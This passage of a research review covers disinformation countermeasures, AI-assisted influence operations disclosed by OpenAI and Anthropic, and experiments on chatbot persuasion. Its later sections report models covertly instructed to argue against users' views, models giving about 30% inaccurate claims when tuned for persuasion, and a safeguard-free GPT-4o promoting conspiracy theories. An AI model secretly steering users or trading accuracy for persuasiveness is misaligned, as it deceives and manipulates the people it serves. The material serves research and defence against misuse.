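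Listeners also became more confident that they could influence their community and somewhat more likely to name poor governance as a national problem. They became more willing to contact the security forces, but they did not trust those forces more or believe more strongly that cooperation makes a village safer. Friends and relatives of the listeners showed no effect.

The drama may have persuaded people that reporting a suspicious stranger is the right thing to do even if they distrust the police. Listeners may also have learned which answer the organisers wanted after being paid to attend for three months, while the control group heard no drama. Security forces in the region often abused the population, so if the effect is real, a campaign that brings them more tips could hurt innocent people unless the forces also behave better.

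Bilali thought the trial might understate the drama's effect, since a normal broadcast lets whole villages hear and discuss it. The trial could also overstate the effect, because ordinary radio audiences are not paid to listen. According to the Association for Psychological Science (2022), Bilali acknowledged that the study did not measure how long the effects lasted or whether intentions turned into behaviour.

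### How prebunking works

Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which compares persuasion to infection. The audience first learns that someone may try to mislead them, then sees a weakened example of the attempt with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

A prebunk can target one claim, but somebody has to guess the rumour in advance. For example, a health ministry that expects a rumour about a new water plant can warn parents that photographs of sick children from another country may circulate. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes 90-second videos that target manipulation techniques instead. The videos explain emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks, using harmless jokes as examples, one of them from the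 cartoon *Family Guy*.

This approach suits a government in two ways. Jon Roozenbeek said in the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation* that the videos make no claims about what is true, so no official has to rule on a disputed fact. The videos also avoid telling people too directly what to believe, which the researchers wrote in Social Science Space (2022) can provoke reactance. Technique videos might also help against AI-written propaganda, since a model can produce a thousand versions of a story that all depend on the same false choice. They would be less useful against forty invented mothers who each calmly describe a sick child, because the deception is the false identity, and none of the five videos teaches viewers to spot that.

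In six laboratory experiments with 6,464 people, the videos improved viewers' ability to recognise the techniques by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. The effects on what people said they would share were smaller, and for two of the five videos they could have been due to chance.

The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30% of these viewers a single test question. One question asked which technique appeared in a headline that presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two options. A similar group who had not seen the advertisements answered the same questions, bringing the total to 22,632 answers.

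Viewers did better on the quiz, with an effect of h = 0.09. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, and when about half of people answer correctly, 0.09 means about 4.5 more correct answers per 100 people. The researchers had set 0.10 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, so the result fell just short. The video on false choices reached 0.13 and the one on emotional language 0.05. Each view would cost less than 4p in advertising. This was good evidence that a short advertisement can teach something to people who wanted to watch another video, but answering a quiz correctly is very different from disbelieving a false story.

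### Google's campaigns in Europe

Jigsaw, the Google unit that helped develop the videos, moved quickly to national campaigns. In 2022 it planned prebunking advertisements for Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, with disinformation about refugees from the war in Ukraine as one theme. Google ran the largest campaign so far before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. It reached more than 120 million YouTube users, according to *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026).

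Google's own surveys on YouTube found an average improvement of 1.53%. If that means percentage points and holds across the whole audience, about 1.8 million more people would have answered a question correctly. This is cheap education on a large scale, but the surveys give governments little evidence about whether anyone voted, shared or believed differently.

Three months after the election, the researchers tested the videos on nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over in 12 EU countries. Some participants watched a prebunking video and others watched Lionel Messi's career highlights. The 50-second videos improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from ordinary ones, but only by about 0.1 standard deviations. Of the three 20-second versions, only the one on discrediting opponents had a clear effect on this measure. Jigsaw and its partner Moonshot made the videos and helped study them,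 but the team registered its hypotheses in advance and reported results unfavorable to the campaign.

After watching any of the videos, people more often accused ordinary, honest posts of using the technique they had just learned about. For the 50-second videos, this effect was 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations. On a separate scale, however, the same viewers did not rate the ordinary posts on that topic as more manipulative. The quiz may explain part of the difference, since it always offered the newly taught technique as an answer, and people tend to use terms they have just learned.

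The sharing results were also mixed. Viewers became more willing to share ordinary posts, but their willingness to share manipulative ones mostly stayed the same. After the long video about scapegoating, they became more willing to share posts that used scapegoating.

### Whether people share less

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, studied what people posted. In 2021 and 2022 they targeted 967,640 Twitter (now X) users, all of whom followed accounts that had posted misinformation, with either a 30-second version of the emotional-language video or an unrelated video. The emotional-language video made no meaningful difference to the emotions people expressed or the news sources they shared. In the first campaign, unreliable sites accounted for about 0.47% of the tweets with links in both groups.

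The video may still have had an effect. To protect privacy, Twitter directed the advertisements at only about 30% of the users on the researchers' list, and about a quarter of those saw the video, or roughly 7.5% of the list. If the video had cut bad sharing by 5% among people who saw it, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 0.4%, far too little to detect in such noisy data. The Nigerian trial reached about six times as large a share of its targets.

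The researchers also showed how easily someone could have claimed a success. When they shortened the analysis period from two days to six hours or one hour, some effects appeared, vanished or reversed. They warned against choosing the period after seeing the data.

They doubted that a better-delivered video would change sharing much. It can only affect people who share falsehoods by mistake, pay attention to the video, remember it and then see a false story they would otherwise have shared. Many people share misinformation out of political loyalty or habit.

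Forecasts of prebunking's effects often rest on unconfirmed assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated prebunking on Twitter, starting from the strongest YouTube result, h = 0.13. The model assumes that the effect carries over to another platform, lasts a full month and reduces sharing proportionally. The paper states these assumptions, but the field trial on Twitter confirmed none of them.

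### Fading and doubt

Estimates of how long prebunking lasts vary widely. Roozenbeek, Lasser and their co-authors cite research in which the effect of the emotional-language video wore off within 48 hours. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which reports five experiments with 11,759 people, found that text and video could remain effective for a month, that the effects of games faded faster, and that reminders helped. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reports effects lasting at least a week, and up to three months or more with reminders. These findings come mainly from study participants who paid attention. A campaign that relies on a single advertisement should probably expect the effect to last only days, and plan to repeat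 the advertisement close to an election.

The European results suggest that whether researchers find that prebunking makes people cynical depends partly on how they ask. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) states its conclusion in its title. Its human experiment, run in July 2026, randomly assigned American adults to five groups. Two groups learned about the strategies behind misinformation, and the others received no briefing or a simpler prompt. About 15% of people in the two strategy groups dropped out, mostly while reading the briefing, compared with 8% in the other groups. The researchers calculated that this could not reverse the direction of their main results. The higher dropout rate still suggests that even people who had signed up for a study found the lesson tiresome, and a voter on YouTube can skip it more easily. General official warnings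 can also lower trust in accurate news, so a government should test for that before running one.

### Who paid and who spoke

In the trials in Nigeria and Burkina Faso, governments provided funding and others delivered the messages. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and the World Bank paid for the Nigerian study, and the video's script mentions neither. The US Agency for International Development funded *Wuro Potal*, which the charity Equal Access International produced and delivered. The 2024 campaign in Europe came from Google, Jigsaw and Moonshot.

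None of these trials compared the same message with and without a government's name on it, so they can't show whether keeping officials out of sight mattered. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Burkina Faso, where facilitators reported that some people stayed away because international organisations had broken promises before. An advertiser could test the question cheaply by randomly adding a ministry's logo to half the videos.

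A government also has reason not to run such a campaign itself, because it would then hold a list of citizens whom software had classed as hateful. The researchers in Nigeria used software to read people's posts and compile a list of 95,140 accounts that it classed as having engaged in ethnic hate. When they checked the list, about one in five accounts did not clearly belong on it. The researchers used the list to decide who would see a plea for peace, but a ministry could use it for something else.

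## Observed AI-assisted influence operations and their impact

Researchers can test peace messages in randomized experiments, but they could not ethically assign voters to receive a foreign government's propaganda, so evidence about real influence operations comes from observing them, usually after they have been detected. A few researchers have studied people's feeds or the output of a propaganda site, but since 2024 most of the evidence has come from AI companies that found propagandists among their own users.

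### Russian trolls on Twitter in 2016

Before the 2016 election, staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter without using generative AI. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examines what they achieved, using a survey of 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account details. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected posts from every account each person followed and counted those from accounts Twitter later identified as foreign fakes.

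An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds in the eight months before the election, mostly because somebody they followed had retweeted it. But in the last month, the average feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

Even that average overstates the typical respondent's exposure, because 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the total. By the study's totals, each of them had roughly 130 Russian posts a day in their feed. The median respondent had none in the final month. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents, so the trolls mostly reached people who already supported Donald Trump.

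Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers before and after the campaign. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, or in how far apart they thought the candidates were. They estimated that exposure moved respondents' votes 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour. The top of that range exceeds his winning margins in Michigan (about 0.2 points, his narrowest) and Wisconsin (0.77 points), but only about 21% of American adults used Twitter, so it comes to about 0.16 points across all adults.

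For nearly all the attitudes they measured, the researchers could rule out an effect above 0.2 standard deviations, but not one of 0.1, which is about what Google's 50-second prebunking videos achieved on a quiz. They knew which posts could have appeared in a person's feed but not which ones the person read, and they did not assign exposure at random. They studied a single platform and did not cover the hacking that was also part of Russia's interference.

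They also suggested that the operation's largest effect may have come from persuading Americans that it had worked, which fed doubts about the election's legitimacy. If so, a government that exaggerates a foreign campaign to warn people about it may increase the campaign's effect.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

DCWeekly.org belonged to a Russian network but looked like a professional news site from Washington, with invented journalists. Its switch to AI let researchers compare its articles before and after. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it mostly copied stories word for word from outlets such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and The Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site. From then on, it used a language model to rewrite stories from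 Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a note that the article favoured Republicans.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of subjects. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the same time, such as in the number of staff. The Hamas attack on Israel that October also gave news sites more to write about.

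To check whether publishing more articles had made them worse, the team showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the site began using AI and ten from after. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main points. The older ones, written by professional propagandists and partisan journalists, were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The participants had agreed to read the articles, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have come across the site or stayed on it.

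The site's biggest success, helping to spread a false story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, probably owed little to the extra articles. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated the story, including members of Congress. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten news mainly served to make the site look real to people who followed links to its false stories. Under the Breakout Scale's wording, a story qualifies for Category Five if a prominent politician repeats it. The yacht story had met that standard by the end of 2023, nearly three years before OpenAI first gave a Category Five rating to an operation it had disrupted.

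### OpenAI's low ratings

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*, the report described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and an Israeli company called STOIC. All had used AI alongside older methods, and none had reached many people. OpenAI rated none of them above Category Two on a scale devised by Ben Nimmo, who by then worked for OpenAI. Nimmo told LAist that AI gave the operators more text and better translations but did not solve their main problem of getting their content in front of people in a credible way.

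OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that likely originated in China. One group, probably working at a private company with provincial governments as clients, posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. The other criticized American tariffs and technology policy. Most of their posts on X drew little or no response. OpenAI rated the tariff campaign Category One and found no meaningful spread from the data center campaign.

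OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centers and because the tariff campaign's wider network had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting a legitimate debate, and its low ratings imply that they added almost nothing to it, but a reader might still conclude that opposition to data centers is a Chinese project.

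An operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was more elaborate. The International Burke Institute described itself as an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 sampled articles from the institute's website came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one article on migration policy to an Australian professor of food chemistry. Fortune (2026) contacted another listed author, who had not known the site was using her name, and found that some listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the charge that it was not a legitimate think tank.

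ChatGPT had little to do with the website. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the articles, and few people saw those posts. Some Telegram channels connected to the operation had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

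### The operations rated Four and Five

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI disclosed two operations that had gone further, getting material into news outlets they did not control.

The Russian operation targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI called it "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a fake research platform called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center employed people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees seem to have written much of what it published themselves.

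The story that spread furthest was about schools in Peru and did not come from the center. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school had held such an event. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

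That reaction is why the operation stood out. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted. The rating makes the event sound more dramatic than it was, since one politician, who presumably already shared the story's view of Bandera, responded to a story about a school on another continent. The Breakout Scale measures how prominent the people repeating a story are, so a Category Five story could have millions of readers or a few thousand.

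Other fakes came closer to causing trouble. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a false recording in which a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz. CyberScoop reports that the government issued a denial. This suggests that officials thought the rumour worth answering, but it doesn't show how many residents believed it. People who expect to lose their water may also act before deciding whether the rumour is true. In Ecuador, fact-checkers debunked a video claiming that the state was secretly recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

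Much of what OpenAI knows comes from reports that the operators had ChatGPT write for their superiors. In those reports they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value. The Russian staff had a reason to make their work look effective to whoever was paying for it, as did the State Department's Digital Outreach Team, which counted angry replies as success.

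The Iranian operation invented seven journalists. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names, mostly on the war between the United States and Iran. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of them and has since removed their author pages. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. But the posts on Daily Kos, an American progressive site, appeared in a community section where anyone can publish without an editor's approval, and CyberScoop reports that the operation's articles often drew few comments or reactions.

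The same operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone liked or answered. OpenAI rated the comments Two and the articles Four. This is the closest these reports come to a controlled comparison, since one team used one company's AI to push similar views through two channels and did better with the one where an editor accepted its work. Part of the gap comes from the scale itself, which gives a Four to material that mainstream outlets carry, even if nobody reads it.

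### Anthropic's cases

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes nine influence operations. Most of the content its investigators found drew little or no genuine response. The operations reached the most people when state media distributed their content.

A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The sites took opposite political sides in different countries, apparently depending on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts on X commented on the articles, but few real people did. The Iranian operation received an impact rating two categories higher, although it had placed only about 100 articles.

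In Malaysia, a platform linked to an Istanbul technology company ran roughly 1,000 fake X accounts and an invented news site. Its dashboard showed figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them, and the platform's business was to manufacture such numbers. It may have been most successful at misleading politicians who saw their view counts and thought the public liked them.

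One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines for videos aimed at rural supporters of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Matching videos appeared on several platforms, but Anthropic could not identify every channel that carried them and found no wider spread.

The operation in the Central African Republic had a better way to reach its audience, an FM station called Radio Lengo Songo. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to prepare the station's daily material. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, created and funded the station in 2017. The operator also had Claude write staff contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and help decide which employees to dismiss. The operator wanted Claude to name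 real people as militants so that the security forces would target them, but Claude refused.

Radio can reach people whom online campaigns miss, as the charity behind *Wuro Potal* knew in Burkina Faso. Wagner, however, had paid for this station years before anyone there could use Claude, so AI made it easier to run but did not bring it listeners.

The table lists the ratings OpenAI and Anthropic gave these operations, along with an Iranian case in which three state propaganda bodies used Claude to plan campaigns and write material.

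| Operation | Main route to an audience | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked tariff campaign | Fake accounts on X | One |
| French agency's news network | Invented news sites and X accounts | Two |
| Malaysian election platform | Fake X accounts and an invented news site | Two |
| Iranian social media comments | Replies and posts on social media | Two |
| International Burke Institute | Invented think tank and Telegram channels | Low Three |
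| Bangladeshi fake news | Videos and livestreams on several platforms | Three |
| Iranian state propaganda bodies | Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
| Central African Republic | Radio station and local news outlets | Four |
| Iranian invented journalists | Articles in independent online outlets | Four |
| "Dark Clark" | Fakes that news outlets and a politician took up | Five |

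### What the companies can see

An AI company sees what people type into its own product. Anthropic says it can't directly observe an operation once the material goes live, so its investigators then rely on public posts, other companies' data and journalism. A social media company sees what is posted on its platform but not how it was made. Neither can tell whether a fake article changed a particular reader's opinion, and the ratings include no audience surveys.

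Operators also use AI tools from more than one company. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that had returned a year after OpenAI first exposed it and had tried other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an operation Anthropic had exposed was run by a group OpenAI had already caught under another name. The companies made that connection only because both had published their findings.

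AI companies have no usage to investigate when operators run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. OpenAI noted in June that Chinese plans for covert online work emphasise locally run Chinese open-weight models. The operators OpenAI catches may therefore be the careless ones. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the Russian staff had used AI as a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that this helped get them caught.

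Leaked documents can show work that an American AI company might never see. In August 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The documents describe a system that gathers social media data, builds profiles of individuals and uses AI to write messages suited to them. Goldstein and Benson reported that GoLaxy had profiles of 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other Americans in public life. The company disputed their account. Such documents are good evidence of what a company wants to sell and whom it has studied, but a company seeking government customers has reason to exaggerate what its system can do. The GoLaxy documents don't establish that any American saw or believed a message from the system.

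The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its cases as notable and novel rather than typical, so their mix is not evidence of a trend. OpenAI exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, but a rise in its ratings from Two to Five could reflect better investigators, a change in what they look for, or one unusually ambitious Russian team.

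Early bans push the ratings the other way. Anthropic disrupted several operations before they could build an audience, so a low rating is weak evidence of how such an operation would have fared if left alone. Impact is hard to judge from the reports because they probably omit the most careful operators and include some others who were banned too early for their impact to be clear.

### Chatbots that repeat the story

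Jessica Brandt described a case in which Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated a fake video's accusation against a Texas Senate candidate. AI may have had no part in inventing the story. The same thing could easily happen again, because journalists take longer to check an accusation than a propagandist takes to invent one.

The Breakout Scale has no obvious place for chatbots that repeat a fake, since a chatbot is not a community, a news outlet or a celebrity. Yet a voter who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true may trust the answer more than a stranger's post, and is unusually open to persuasion because they went looking for information. But the video's 850,000 views on X might include a great many people who scrolled past, and the number who then asked a chatbot may have been tiny. The companies that run the chatbots could count those questions. An outside researcher could put the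 same question to several chatbots every few hours after a fake appears and record how long each keeps repeating it.

The French agency designed its articles to improve its sites' standing with search engines. If chatbots draw on such sites when better sources are missing, even articles that nobody reads could influence their answers. Anthropic did not report that this had happened.

### Whether distribution is still the bottleneck

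Strong evidence suggests that distribution is still the hard part of an influence operation. The French agency's thousands of articles found almost no audience, and the operation with the highest rating used AI more for office paperwork than for propaganda. OpenAI did not see the Russian team use ChatGPT to create campaign material in most of its work. The company concluded that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Russians recruited unwitting freelance journalists in 2020, and their counterparts hired unwitting researchers in 2026. On this reading, operators still need a radio station, a staff of real people or an outlet willing to publish them, and AI has only cut the cost of everything else.

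Linvill's view of the Iranian case points to a different conclusion. He told NPR that AI did more than save the operators effort, because it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier. Editors at small outlets may never meet their contributors, and clumsy English used to be a useful warning. If AI removes that warning, it helps operators get published as well as write faster. The chatbots in the Texas case also filtered what reached readers, with even less information than an editor has.

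Volume could matter as well. If a real outlet picks up one false story in 500, an operation that publishes 50 will probably get none picked up, while one that publishes 5,000 should expect about ten successes. But the French network suggests that pickups don't rise with volume in this way when the stories sit on unknown sites and no one vouches for them. AI seems to have made distribution easier mainly where a person or system decides what to pass on by judging the text alone.

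For the Iranian operation, the most useful figure would be the number of pitches editors rejected. If the invented journalists sent 150 articles to get 100 published, fluent writing was nearly all they needed, but if they sent 10,000, most editors were still stopping them.

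## Experiments on AI persuasion and AI-delivered correction

Most of the influence operations that AI companies have exposed used AI to write posts and articles for a general audience. A chatbot can also argue with one person at a time and answer that person's objections. Researchers have tested this in randomised experiments, some of them far larger than any on counter-narratives. Some tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views, and others whether it could talk them out of false beliefs, the use most likely to tempt a government.

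### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models and then rated the statement again. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but conversations with a persuading model lasted nine minutes on average. Those conversations moved agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

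Among participants contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained. The conversations had also been 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* a similar experiment on candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot arguing for her. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was not a huge effect but was larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The effects were bigger in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage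 point. That comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because the advertising figure refers to votes, and a person can move four points on a rating scale without changing their vote.

In a fairer comparison involving 5,267 people, Chen and colleagues found that a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage was no more persuasive than a 30- to 60-second campaign video.

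*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to research their topics and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours studying the AI that beat them. Much of the AI advantage may therefore disappear where people write briefly, such as in the comments under a post.

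These experiments measured opinions, but influence operations often aim to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of their two experiments, a conversation with a model that urged participants to sign raised the share who did by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, but the researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate link between the two effects.

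The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An operation that wants its sympathisers to protest may therefore gain more from a chatbot than the research on opinions suggests, although joining a protest takes much more effort than signing a petition.

### Information and inaccurate claims

In the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model's size, training, instructions and knowledge of the user. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Giving it personal information about the user added only 0.4 points, which gives little support to fears of propaganda tuned to each voter's psychology. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

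Instructions mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Training could also make up for a model's small size. The researchers built a second model to predict how much a reply would shift the user's views. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift them most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Operators who avoid the AI companies' services may therefore give up little persuasive power.

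Many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

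The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model told to produce twenty facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones and start making false claims. A government would probably lose little persuasive power by forbidding its chatbot to invent things, but it would still need to check what the chatbot said. According to Nature Asia (2025), Vargiu and Nai warned that models in the candidate experiment had spread inaccuracies even when told to be truthful.

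### From the laboratory to the electorate

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to take part. A campaign has to find people willing to talk, so its effect on an election depends on how many voters finish a conversation. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot moves everyone who finishes a conversation by an average of 5 points, and 1 voter in 1,000 finishes one:

- Shift in the whole electorate = effect on those who finish × share of voters who finish
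- 5 points × 0.001 = 0.005 points

In an electorate of 10 million, 10,000 people would finish a conversation. If the 5-point shift translated directly into votes, the candidate would gain 500 votes, and perhaps 200 would remain a month later if the effect faded as it did in Britain. To shift the whole electorate by one point, the campaign would need 2 million people to finish a conversation.

Recruiting voters would be a bigger obstacle than cost. At the $3.68 per conversation that Chen and colleagues estimated, 10,000 conversations would cost about $37,000. But hardly anyone responded to their advertisement, even when it offered a dollar, so a campaign could soon run out of willing voters. Those who do volunteer are probably unusually interested in politics, and such people tend to be hard to persuade.

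A chatbot that people already use would not have to recruit them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used the ordinary assistant throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the subject.

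Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden arguments changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could have been due to chance, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

The assistant had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. Assigning the assistant the hidden instruction raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 effect of assignment by 0.51, as in the Nigerian trial, gives an effect of about 0.07 among the people reached. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation,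 so a passing mention appears to be much less persuasive than a full argument.

Users also rated the altered assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing customers. Many Americans have no firm opinion on basic income, which should have made persuasion easier, but the researchers deliberately kept the instruction mild, which may have weakened the effect. They did not test what happens when someone outside the company fills the web with biased sources for a chatbot to find. A foreign operator could do this, but can't rewrite the instructions of another company's product.

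### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

A government that wants to correct false beliefs could use the same kind of conversation. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Believers in the same theory often have different reasons, so a standard rebuttal leaves many of those reasons unanswered. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that belief fell by about 20% on average. The effect had not faded when the researchers checked two months later.

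Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the experiment, changing one feature at a time to find out why it worked. In two experiments with 2,193 people, belief fell by 10.9 and 14.6 points on a 100-point scale after the standard conversation, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated subject. Halving the length of the replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no clear difference. A single tailored message produced about 79% of the effect. But when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

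This supports the explanation that people respond to good evidence about the claim they actually hold. But even in the more successful of the two experiments, average belief fell only from 80.5 to 65.9, so the typical participant still thought the theory was more likely true than false. About 23% of those who had leaned towards believing it ended up leaning towards disbelief.

The method also seems to work soon after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations with Google's Gemini in July 2024, about a week after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally. However, reporters can establish many facts in a week. In the Texas Senate case, chatbots were repeating a fake accusation by the next morning, when a chatbot trying to correct it would also have had little evidence.

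Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered their belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The standard version had almost as large an effect in both directions. Participants also thought the chatbot promoting the theory made better arguments and gave them more new information than the one arguing against it.

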